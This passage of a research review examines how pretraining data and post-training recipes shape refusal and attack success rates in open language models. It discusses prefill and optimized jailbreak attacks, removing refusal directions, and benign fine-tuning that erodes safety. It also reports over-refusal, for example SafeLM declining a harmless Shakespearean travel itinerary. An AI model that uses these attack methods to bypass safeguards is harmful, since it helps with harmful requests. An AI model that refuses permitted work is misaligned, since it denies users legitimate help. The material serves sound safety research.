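A low similarity between two directions is also compatible with Arditi and colleagues' result. For example, harmful requests might shift a base model's activations by 1 unit along the assistant's refusal direction and by 5 units along an unrelated direction that tracks wording. A test along the assistant's direction would then show a difference between harmful and harmless requests. But the base model's own direction would combine both shifts, so its cosine similarity to the assistant's (where 1 means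 identical and 0 means unrelated) would be only 1/√(1² + 5²), or about 0.2.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested a base model and four later checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller model than Olmo 3, on 60 harmful requests. Removing the base model's own direction changed almost nothing, but the base model rarely refused anyway, so its refusal rate had little room to fall. Du and colleagues found that removing the direction from the Llama base model also had little effect, lowering refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, but adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. The OLMo base model might respond the same way, and adding the direction would be an easy way to find out.

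The results are consistent if base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests and can connect that distinction to refusal, while post-training strengthens the connection and changes its form. How much of the connection exists before post-training probably varies between model families. Size alone does not seem to explain the variation, since Qwen 1.5 0.5B had a working direction and is smaller than the OLMo model.

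Labunets also found direct evidence that post-training data shape the direction. He trained the OLMo assistant to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different opening words, and compared the models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. When the openings were more varied, removing a single direction prevented fewer refusals. Always starting refusals with "I'm sorry" can therefore make them easier to remove, even if the model's ability to recognize harm came from pretraining.

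## Swapping post-training recipes between released base models

Some developers have post-trained the same base model more than once, and others have applied one recipe to several base models. Investigators can use these releases to get a partial idea of how a base model would have turned out under another developer's post-training, which they cannot learn from one model's checkpoints.

### The same base with different post-training

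Alibaba post-trained each of two base models, Qwen3-Next 80B and Qwen3 30B, into an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that reasons first. Mistral did the same with Ministral 3 14B, but calls the second version Reasoning. The two models in each pair share a base, so a difference between them cannot come from the pretraining data or from randomness in the pretraining run.

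Li and colleagues tested all six models and found large differences within both Qwen pairs. In their worst-case ranking, Qwen3-Next Thinking was the second-safest of 32 models, while Qwen3-Next Instruct ranked below Gemma 3 12B, which is less than a sixth of its size. But the Thinking versions tended to be less safe than the Instruct versions on ordinary prompts, and safer when the researchers put attack text at the start of the response.

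The position of that text may explain part of the reversal. In a Thinking model it starts the reasoning, so the model can still reconsider before it answers, whereas in an Instruct model it starts the answer. Ordinary prompts therefore give a fairer comparison of what each version's safety training achieved.

Ministral 3's Instruct version was consistently safer than its Reasoning version, a pattern Li and colleagues did not see in any of the other twelve families. Olmo 3 Instruct was also safer than Olmo 3 Think. Training a base model to reason does not seem to have a fixed effect on safety, and the result probably depends on what else each developer put into its instruct and reasoning recipes.

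Alibaba's first version of Qwen3 30B, from April 2025, could answer with or without reasoning, and the separate Thinking version followed in July. With reasoning on, these were their ASRs on SORRY-Bench under the stronger attacks:

| | Attack text in the prompt | Attack text in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, April 2025 | 16.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking, July 2025 | 2.0% | 15.2% |

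The two versions have the same size and design, which suggests that they share a base model, although Li and colleagues do not confirm this. If they share one, new post-training lowered the ASR by 15 points under one attack and 20 under the other. The 15-point drop is larger than the largest of the three gaps between families of similar size in the same test, which was 12 points.

### The wrong parent for a distilled model

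To measure how distillation from R1 affected safety, an investigator has to compare each distilled model with the Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek started from.

In the Huawei study's most striking result, Li and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama on AdvBench with misleading text at the end of the prompt, and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.9% before distillation and 58.6% after it. Their "before" model was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but the licence notes on the hosting company DeepInfra's model page, *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*, give the parent as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

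If the licence notes are right, the two models also differ in the version of Llama they are built on, so the 51-point rise does not isolate the effect of distillation. The correct baseline would be the ASR of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct under the same attack, but that model was not among the 32 in the study.

Other tests suggest that the newer Llama is somewhat less safe. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports safety scores of 76.4 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 70.4 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, where higher is safer. A difference of that size would account for only a small part of the 51 points. But the score is an average over several benchmarks, none of which use this attack, so it is only a rough guide. Distillation probably weakened the model's safety, and testing one more model would show by how much.

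Even with the correct parent, this comparison would not swap recipes, because DeepSeek trained the 70B model on top of Meta's finished assistant. A rise in ASR would show how much of Meta's safety training was lost, which can also happen in benign fine-tuning.

The other distillations had mixed results. Distillation made two Qwen models safer under the attack in the prompt, although Li and colleagues conclude that it systematically weakens safety. The stronger version of that attack succeeded 16.1% of the time against one of the two, Qwen3 8B, and 9.0% of the time against its distilled version. With the attack text in the response, the rates were almost equal, at 36.5% and 37.3%. The researchers say the Qwen2.5 14B and 32B distillations started from base models, which had no safety post-training to lose.

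The Qwen2.5 results also show that the same data can affect base models differently. According to DeepInfra's page, DeepSeek fine-tuned its Qwen2.5 distillations on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Under the prompt attack, this fine-tuning made the 32B model safer but hardly improved the 14B model or a 7B model specialized for mathematics.

### Meta's recipe and Tülu 3 on the same Llama base

A better comparison would use two complete recipes that start from the same base model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) provides one by applying the Allen Institute's post-training recipe to the Llama 3.1 base models, which Meta had already turned into its own Instruct models.

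In Walsh and colleagues' tests of the 8-billion-parameter versions, the Tülu 3 model scored 75.4 on safety and Meta's Instruct model scored 70.2. The two post-training recipes differ in almost everything, including safety data, so the 5-point difference is the effect of the whole recipe on this base model.

Lambert and colleagues also repeated the SFT of the 8B model with only the safety data removed, and the safety score after SFT fell from 93.1 to 74.7. This 18-point drop is more than three times the difference between the two complete recipes.

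The other SFT data included conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT that probably contains refusals, so the remaining 74.7 is not a measure of the Llama base model's safety.

Lambert and colleagues compared their 70-billion-parameter model with two more Llama assistants of the same size, Hermes 3 and Nemotron. Hermes 3 started from the Llama 3.1 base model, so it is another example of independent post-training. Nemotron started from Meta's Instruct model and so inherited some of Meta's safety training.

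A similar comparison is possible at 8 billion parameters. DeepInfra's page lists the Llama 3.1 8B base model as the parent of DeepSeek's smallest distilled Llama. If that is correct, the distilled model, Tülu 3 8B and Meta's Instruct model are three different post-trainings of the same base, and an investigator could test all three with the same prompts in a day or so.

### Tülu 3 on Llama and OLMo 2

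Walsh and colleagues applied the Tülu 3 recipe to the base models of OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. Combined with the Llama results, this fills three of the four cells in a two-by-two table of bases and recipes:

| Safety score, higher is safer | Meta's recipe | Tülu 3 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B base | missing | 93.3 |

The finished OLMo 2 model scored 23.1 points higher than Meta's Llama. Switching from Meta's recipe to Tülu 3 on the Llama base accounts for 5.2 of those points, and switching from the Llama base to OLMo 2 under Tülu 3 accounts for the other 17.9, or 77% of the gap. Replacing the base first could give a different split, but testing that requires applying Meta's recipe to the OLMo 2 base, and Meta has not released the data for its recipe.

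One reason to distrust the 77% is that the Allen Institute has published two scores for the same Tülu 3 8B model. Lambert and colleagues reported 85.5, while the later paper reported 75.4. If 85.5 were correct and the other scores in the table stayed the same, the recipe would account for 15.3 points of the gap and the base for 7.8, making the recipe the main cause. However, a change in the tests could have affected the other models' scores too. An investigator should retest all three models before drawing any conclusion.

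The other reason is that the OLMo 2 models received a slightly different recipe from Llama. Walsh and colleagues changed some of the DPO prompts and used only models with permissive licences to write the answers. They also included answers from early versions of OLMo 2 and extended the RL stage. They found that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than Llama.

If an investigator uses the same training settings, such as the learning rate, for both base models, one may learn much less from the data than the other, and the difference will look like an effect of pretraining. Tuning the settings for each model means the recipes are no longer identical, but it is usually the better choice because a developer who adopted another company's data would do the same. The investigator should choose the settings based on general ability rather than safety, because otherwise the tuning itself could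 create or hide a safety gap.

The OLMo 2 base model also reflects more than one kind of training. About 17% of its 50-billion-token midtraining mix was instruction data from a collection called Flan, so the model had been trained to follow instructions before the Tülu 3 recipe began.

### Where the OLMo 2 models diverged

Walsh and colleagues post-trained OLMo 2 models of four sizes and reported a safety score after each stage.

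| OLMo 2 model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

After SFT, the four models were within 1.4 points of one another. The spread grew to 3.8 points after DPO and 7.4 points after RL. The SFT data contained refusals for the models to imitate, while RL rewarded correct mathematics and exact instruction following. The models seem to have converged while learning to refuse, then diverged during training with other aims.

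The Llama model may have followed a similar path. In Lambert and colleagues' tests, Tülu 3 8B's safety score fell from 93.1 after SFT to 85.5 at the end of post-training. OLMo 2 7B's fell from 94.6 to 93.3. If scores from the two papers are comparable, the two base models were almost equally safe after SFT, and most of the gap appeared later. Lu and colleagues' small Olmo models showed a similar pattern, with equal refusal rates after SFT but different rates after DPO.

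The differences between OLMo 2 sizes are not purely effects of the base model. The 1B and 32B models had slightly different SFT data and a different RL algorithm from the other two, and they also lost the most in the RL stage. If each size had only one RL run, chance could also explain some of the differences.

### The same safety data on several models

Neuwinger and colleagues came closer to holding the training data fixed. They built MSafeTemp, a large multilingual safety dataset that pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, and mixed it with general instruction data. They fine-tuned five checkpoints on this mixture for one pass, then applied DPO.

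Of the five, only the original Apertus 8B base had no earlier post-training. The other four were finished assistants that already had their developers' safety training. The table gives the ASR on the translated HarmBench prompts and the share of harmless variants refused.

| Starting checkpoint | ASR at start | ASR after SFT | ASR after DPO | Harmless refused at start | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
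| Apertus 8B base | not comparable | 3.3% | 1.5% | not comparable | 13.5% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B Instruct | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B Instruct | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

The four assistants' ASRs differed by up to 19.2 points at the start and by at most 2.6 points after SFT. Some of this convergence is unavoidable when ASRs are so close to zero, but the odds of an unsafe answer converged too. Olmo's odds were about 12 times those of Apertus v1.5 at the start and 2.3 times after DPO.

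This strong convergence suggests that a shared safety dataset can override most differences between assistants, whatever their origin. SFT on the dataset temporarily made Apertus v1.5 slightly less safe, raising its attack success rate (ASR) from 2.3% to 3.0%.

However, these tests favour a finding of convergence. Neuwinger and colleagues kept the HarmBench prompts out of the training data, but they made the training and test prompts with the same template method. PolyTox, a separate test of toxic text in many languages, is a more independent check. The assistants' unsafe rates on PolyTox ranged from 4.4% to 7.8% before SFT and from 6.7% to 11.7% after it, so SFT moved them further apart. After DPO, all four rates were between 5.7% and 6.1%. Llama and the original Apertus were less safe than before SFT, and the other two were safer.

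The convergence after DPO is harder to attribute to shared data, because Neuwinger and colleagues drew the preference pairs from each model's own answers. They used the same examples for every model only in the SFT stage.

Over-refusal rates did not converge. Olmo started out refusing the fewest harmless requests and ended up refusing the most, at 19.8% compared with 5.3% to 6.3% for the others. The same thing happened on the second set of prompts, where Olmo finished at 13.7% and the other three at 2.6% to 8.0%. Comparing ASRs alone would not show this gap.

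Olmo's mostly English pretraining is one possible explanation. The model may recognize the general form of a harmful request in Swahili without understanding the word that makes a particular request harmless. If so, Olmo should refuse harmless requests mainly when they are translated, and much less often in English. Results broken down by language could test this, but they could not fully separate the effects of pretraining from those of Olmo's original post-training, because Olmo was already a finished assistant when the experiment began.

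The two Apertus 8B checkpoints, one originally a base model and the other an assistant, give some idea of how much earlier post-training matters. After the same treatment, their HarmBench ASRs were 1.5% and 1.4%, respectively. Their over-refusal rates were also close on HarmBench, at 7.7% and 6.3%, but differed more on OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, at 23.7% and 34.6%. The assistant's original safety training had almost no lasting effect on ASR in this family, but it may have left the model somewhat more prone to over-refusal.

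The improvement came with a loss of general ability. Llama's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 84.0 to 68.5, and Olmo's fell from 83.0 to 76.2. A developer would probably not release a model after losing this much ability, and a gentler recipe might leave larger differences between families.

Nguyen and colleagues found less convergence. When they gave the base models of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B the same supervised fine-tuning, Llama's attack success rate remained 27 points higher. The two studies differ in their training data, test prompts and starting checkpoints, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. Running the MSafeTemp training on the Qwen, Llama and Olmo base models would show whether the convergence depends on starting from models that have already been post-trained.

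### Cross-tuning and cognitive biases

All these experiments leave part of the two-by-two table empty. Itzhak and colleagues filled all four cells, but they measured cognitive biases instead of safety. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

The researchers used two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, and each model's own instruction dataset. OLMo's dataset, Tulu 2, consists mainly of conversations with an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to roughly match Tulu 2 in size. They then trained each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, which produced twelve models.

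They chose OLMo and T5 because instruction tuning had pushed some of the models' biases in opposite directions. One was a tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. The bias score for valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo and rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5. If the instruction data caused this contrast, swapping the datasets should reverse it.

The tests covered 32 biases. For each one, the researchers compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to a version designed to trigger the bias. To test anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first mentioning a figure of 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the trigger had no systematic effect.

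Bias scores varied slightly more between random seeds than scores on a knowledge test did, and some biases were strong with one seed and almost absent with another. Bias scores averaged over the three seeds correlated with those of the original released model at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues consider this a sign of stability, but a correlation of 0.49 means that one set of scores accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other.

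To compare the causes, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and asked whether the points grouped better by base model or by dataset. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the models in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

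| Grouping | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

Grouping by base model did clearly better. It did about as well as an algorithm that searched for the best two groups without using any training information. When the algorithm used more detailed scores, its groups matched the base models with two exceptions. Most models also kept the direction of their base model's bias on the tests that had originally set OLMo and T5 apart.

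The effect is smaller than the title *Planted in Pretraining* might suggest. Models with the same base were 11% closer together than models with different bases, and models with the same dataset were 4% closer than models with different datasets. The silhouette score of 0.104 means the two groups overlap a good deal. The base model mattered more than the dataset, but neither determined most of a model's pattern of biases.

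The design may also have exaggerated the influence of the base models. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so they are probably less alike than most pairs of modern base models. The researchers also trained the models with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters instead of changing all the old ones. This could have kept each model closer to its base. They confirmed that LoRA gave at least 85% of the original improvement on the knowledge test, but did not show that it changed biases as much as full training would.

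A second comparison partly answers both objections. Itzhak and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fully fine-tuned on either Tulu 2 or ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations shared by users. These two base models are much more alike, and none of the fine-tuning used LoRA. The models again grouped by base model. But the people who trained them did not use matched settings, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

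### Does the same hold for refusal?

The cross-tuning result probably doesn't carry over to plain harmful requests. Neither Flan nor Tulu 2 was designed to teach models to resist anchoring, so any effect they had on it was incidental, but developers train refusal directly. If the study's instruction data had included as many examples of ignoring a misleading number as Olmo 3's SFT data has safety prompts, the models might well have grouped by instruction dataset on anchoring.

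The safety experiments support this. Removing the safety data from Tülu 3 changed its score by 18 points, and training four assistants on MSafeTemp narrowed their spread from 19 points to less than 3. Grouping these models by their ASR on HarmBench would separate them by whether they had received the MSafeTemp data much more clearly than by family. Apertus v1.5 would be the exception, because it was already about as safe as the models trained on that data.

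The base model may matter more when a request is unlike anything in the safety data, because how the model generalizes to such a request depends on what it learned earlier. Possible examples are Olmo's over-refusal after the MSafeTemp training and the gap that Nguyen and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen.

Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B would be a good pair for a recipe swap because they are close in size and their developers have released the base models and the post-training data. Neuwinger and colleagues gave one dataset to several models, and Walsh and colleagues applied one recipe to a second base, but neither group swapped recipes between two families in both directions. An investigator could do this by training each of these two base models with each recipe, using three seeds for each of the four combinations.

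Three seeds would be enough to detect fairly large effects. If the ASR varies between post-training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2 × 2 / √3, or about 2.3 points. An interaction of 5 points would then be detectable, but one of 2 points would not.

The investigator would also have to decide how to handle training data that comes from the model itself, as in the charter stage of Apertus 1.5. Reusing the answers from Apertus would keep the data identical but train Olmo on another model's mistakes. Generating new answers with Olmo would follow the recipe more faithfully, but the data would depend on the base model. Running the experiment with and without the charter stage would show whether this choice matters.

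The tests should range from plain English requests to translations and jailbreaks, with matching harmless prompts for each. If refusal works as suggested here, the recipe should explain most of the gap on plain English requests, and the base model's share should grow as the prompts become less like the training data. If the models' responses cluster by base model rather than by recipe even on plain requests, refusal is more like cognitive biases than the MSafeTemp results suggest.

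## Changing the pretraining data and keeping post-training fixed

Recipe swaps compare whole base models, so they can't isolate the effect of pretraining data. To isolate it, researchers train small models from scratch on different versions of a corpus, then give every model the same post-training. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 use this method, mostly with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Any difference between the models within a study comes from the data or from chance, and only one study reports training every version twice.

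### Filtering and rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They scored web documents for harm from 0 (safest) to 5 (worst) and used the scores to change the corpus.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the documents with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained what was harmful about their subject. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal. They then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles, which they call moral education.

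They also scattered a special marker, or harm tag, through text that had scored as harmful. As the model writes, a decoding method called SafeBeam compares several continuations at once and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

All the models went through the same instruction tuning, on general conversations plus the WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak safety data, except that models pretrained with harm tags were also tuned on some tagged examples.

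Before instruction tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful prompts written as unfinished text was 44% for the ordinary base model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After instruction tuning, every model's ASR on four standard benchmarks was close to zero.

The difference reappeared after benign fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues trained each assistant on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and repeated the safety tests.

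| Pretraining data | ASR after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 and rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harm tags | 8.4% |

These figures mainly measure how much fine-tuning eroded refusals, since the models started from similar rates. The starting point is a little unclear, however, because Maini and colleagues say fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's ASR, which would put it at about 10% beforehand rather than near zero. The 8.4% probably also depends on SafeBeam, in which case part of the last improvement comes from the decoding method.

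Maini and colleagues describe moral education as the largest gain, but it lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5. They added each ingredient on top of the previous ones, so a different order might have given different figures. The benefit of rewriting also depends on the baseline. It is 5.2 points relative to the unfiltered corpus and 10.2 points relative to the safest documents alone.

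Because the refusal dialogues closely resemble ordinary post-training data, adding them to pretraining tests whether it helps a model to see refusals earlier and more often. It doesn't test whether cleaner web pages make a model safer. The harm tags allow a more direct test of timing. Using them only in instruction tuning gave an attack success rate of about 30% after the mathematics training, almost four times the rate from using them in pretraining.

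Surprisingly, training only on the safest documents raised the ASR by 5 points. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe text and so not learning how to respond to it. But this model also had an ASR near zero after instruction tuning, so it had learned to refuse. At most, its refusals were easier to erode. Strict filtering also removes a lot of useful knowledge, which could have made the model generally weaker. A 5-point difference between two pretraining runs could also be due to chance.

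### When the safer text arrives

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewritten documents, refusal dialogues, harm tags and post-training data as the earlier study, again with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 600 billion tokens. Three models trained on only the safest documents for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, then switched to the full set of interventions. A fourth trained on only the safest documents throughout.

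They tested each model with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely. The table gives the switching point that led to the lowest ASR.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks optimized against each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

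With SafeBeam, starting early was best in the first three tests. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on the model to predict the harm tag, and a model trained with the tag throughout pretraining has had more training in predicting it. Open-weight models don't normally come with SafeBeam, so the results for ordinary sampling are more relevant to safety differences between model families.

Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on the safest documents was the least safe of the four. This fits Maini and colleagues' result but doesn't replicate it, because none of the four main versions was trained on unfiltered text. The comparison shows only that training on the safest documents alone produced a less safe model than training on the safest documents followed by the interventions.

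The design also varies the timing and quantity of safety data together. A model that switched to the modified corpus at the start trained on it for all 600 billion tokens, while one that switched 60% of the way through trained on it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too because more safety data did not consistently give safer models. However, that could also happen if timing didn't matter, because safety data might make models less safe beyond some optimal amount. Giving each model the same 100 billion tokens of safety data at different points in training would separate the effects of timing and quantity.

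Switching earlier did not make the models noticeably less useful. The model that switched at the start averaged 37.2% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 36.1% for the one that never switched. With ordinary sampling, the models that switched at 0% or 20% were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small amount of unpleasant text can make a model better. They added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive discussions, to C4, a cleaned web corpus. They then trained Olmo models with 1 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0% to 25% 4chan data, in steps of 5 percentage points. The amount of clean text stayed constant, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

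Their main outcome was toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language, rather than compliance with harmful requests. An automatic rating service called Perspective API scored the models' continuations from 0 to 100. These are the scores on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups:

| Treatment after pretraining | No toxic text | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
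| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting some of the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. It requires no further training.

The 4chan posts made the base model more toxic, as expected, but made every treated model less toxic. They raised the toxicity score by 8.1 points before DPO and lowered it by 11.4 points after DPO, so the interaction between pretraining and post-training is large, at −19.5 points. Comparing only the two base models would have given the wrong direction for the effect after post-training.

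The size of the benefit depends heavily on the treatment. After SFT, it was only 1.7 points. The figures for strong steering exaggerate the benefit, because strong steering damaged the toxic-data model's general ability to predict text more than the other model's. Weak steering is a fairer comparison because the damage was small and about equal in both models, and the benefit was still 20 points.

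Adding toxic text helped only up to a point. After DPO, the score fell from 38.9 with no 4chan posts to 26.9 with 4chan posts at 15% of the data, then rose to 29.3 at 20%. The amount of clean text stayed constant, so the models with more 4chan posts also trained for longer, which may have helped them a little. But longer training alone would not explain why the base models became more toxic or why the benefit shrank beyond 15%.

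The team also ran a test more directly related to safety differences, using automatically optimized jailbreaks on 200 harmful prompts. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean-data model and 82% against the model with 10% toxic data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. This 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be chance. The evidence that toxic pretraining data helps against jailbreaks is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it helps against toxic language.

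### Does a model have to represent harm to refuse it?

The 4chan experiment and Maini and colleagues' filtering result suggest a similar explanation. To refuse only harmful requests, a model must be able to tell them from harmless ones, and it may learn to do this better from a corpus that contains some harmful text.

Kenneth Li and colleagues give the idea a geometric form. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so some features have to share directions. For a feature i whose direction is the unit vector vᵢ, they define:

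entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

A value of 0 means the feature has a direction to itself, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another feature. If a corpus contains little toxic text, toxicity may share a direction with something common and unrelated. Suppressing toxicity would then also damage the unrelated feature.

They tested this in a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, where the average entanglement can't go below 0.43. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, and it fell sharply as the researchers made those patterns more common. In the Olmo models, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head. Average accuracy was only about 1 percentage point higher in the model with 25% toxic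 data than in the clean-data model, but more heads had unusually high accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

The explanation fits the steering results well but the refusal results less well. In the models Sam and colleagues trained, better recognition of harm did not lead directly to safer behaviour. They also used probes, which separated safe from unsafe web text most clearly in models that had the harm tags from the start of pretraining. Yet under ordinary sampling, the safest models were generally the ones that switched later.

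A more serious challenge comes from *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used an artificial world where the researchers controlled every fact. They invented thousands of drugs and their effects, some of them dangerous, and trained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of statements about these drugs and effects. Asking what a drug does counts as harmless, even if the effect is dangerous, but asking which drug would produce a dangerous effect counts as harmful. All the models learned to refuse the harmful questions in SFT.

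After every statement that went from a dangerous effect to a drug was removed from the training data, the model still gave correct harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the attacker supplied the start of the response, and 43.2% of the time after benign fine-tuning. It had learned that drug B causes heart failure and could work out the reverse. Rewriting those statements as warnings was worse than removing them, with rates of 43.0% before benign fine-tuning and 62.0% after. By contrast, Maini and colleagues found that adding rewritten documents was better than training on the safest ones alone.

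Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought both rates close to zero. If a model had to see harmful material to be safe, this model should have been the least safe. It was safe because it didn't know the answers, but the removal also lowered its general accuracy from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Filtering can therefore make a model safer by removing the knowledge that a harmful answer requires, but it may also weaken the model's refusals by removing examples that help it recognize harm. Which effect is larger probably depends on how specific the required knowledge is. A model can't guess the effects of an invented drug, but it can write an insult or a plan for a simple fraud after reading only respectable text. This would explain why strict filtering worked in the artificial world but not in Maini and colleagues' experiment, although nobody has tested it on both kinds of request in the same models.

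### Safety labels in the middle of the text

*Beyond Safe Data* mainly proposes teaching a model to check its own writing. Jinhan Li and colleagues divided a corpus of 100 billion tokens of educational web text into segments of up to about 100 words. After each segment they inserted a short label from a safety classifier, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. The text ends after an "Unsafe" label, so the model also learns to stop there. A second version adds a brief hint about the content of the next segment.

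The labels made the base models safer before any post-training. On harmful prompts written as unfinished text, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 9.89%, compared with 2.92% with labels and 1.01% with labels and hints.

The rates are hard to compare with those from other studies. Maini and colleagues reported 44% for their ordinary base model, using the same prompts and 1.7-billion-parameter architecture. The two models were trained on different amounts of text, and the teams may have scored the answers differently. The 34-point gap between these two ordinary models is about five times the effect of the labels.

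To find out whether the benefit survives post-training, the researchers added labels to the pretraining data, the SFT data, both or neither. The result is a complete two-by-two table. These are the rates of unsafe answers to 330 harmful requests when an attacker had supplied the first few characters of the response:

| | Ordinary SFT | SFT with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64.2% | 17.7% |
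| Pretraining with labels | 65.5% | 7.5% |

After ordinary SFT, the labels in pretraining made no difference, and the improvement seen in the base model disappeared. The increase of 1.2 points amounts to 4 requests. Under optimized jailbreaks, labels in pretraining alone left the unsafe rate almost unchanged on one set of prompts and raised it from 35.7% to 60.2% on another.

When the SFT data also contained labels, labels in pretraining lowered the unsafe rate by a further 10.2 points. Averaged over both orders, as before, pretraining accounts for 4.5 points of the 56.8-point total improvement and post-training for the other 52.3. The interaction is still clear when measured in odds. Labels in pretraining barely changed the odds of an unsafe answer under ordinary SFT but cut them by more than 60% under SFT with labels, so what the model learned from them helped only if post-training maintained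 it.

The fine-tuning results depend on who controls the model. A developer who runs the fine-tuning can mix in about 30 of its own SFT examples and prompt the model to begin with a label. With both protections, the unsafe rate stayed at 0% after training on mathematics and reached 7.0% after training on harmful answers. A user with open weights can leave out both, and the rates then rose to 20.75% after mathematics and 79.5% after harmful answers. For the version with hints, the unsafe rate went from 0% to 33.5% after the mathematics training.

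It isn't clear whether 20.75% is better or worse than an ordinary model would do, because the ordinary model tested was also trained on the extra SFT examples. Testing one trained without those examples would show whether the labels give an open-weight model any protection.

They also tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. Like the ordinary model, it refused nearly all plain harmful requests. But when an attacker supplied the start of the response, it gave unsafe answers 60.9% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the ordinary model. SafeLM also tended to refuse harmless requests. For example, it declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, saying this would be culturally inappropriate.

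SafeLM had six times as much pretraining as the model it was compared with, and different post-training, so comparing these two released models can't isolate the effect of the rewritten corpus. The comparison does give a reason to doubt that resistance to benign fine-tuning and resistance to jailbreaks go together.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Text about AI in the pretraining corpus can also affect a model. The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to predict such text might imitate those systems when told that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens in midtraining.

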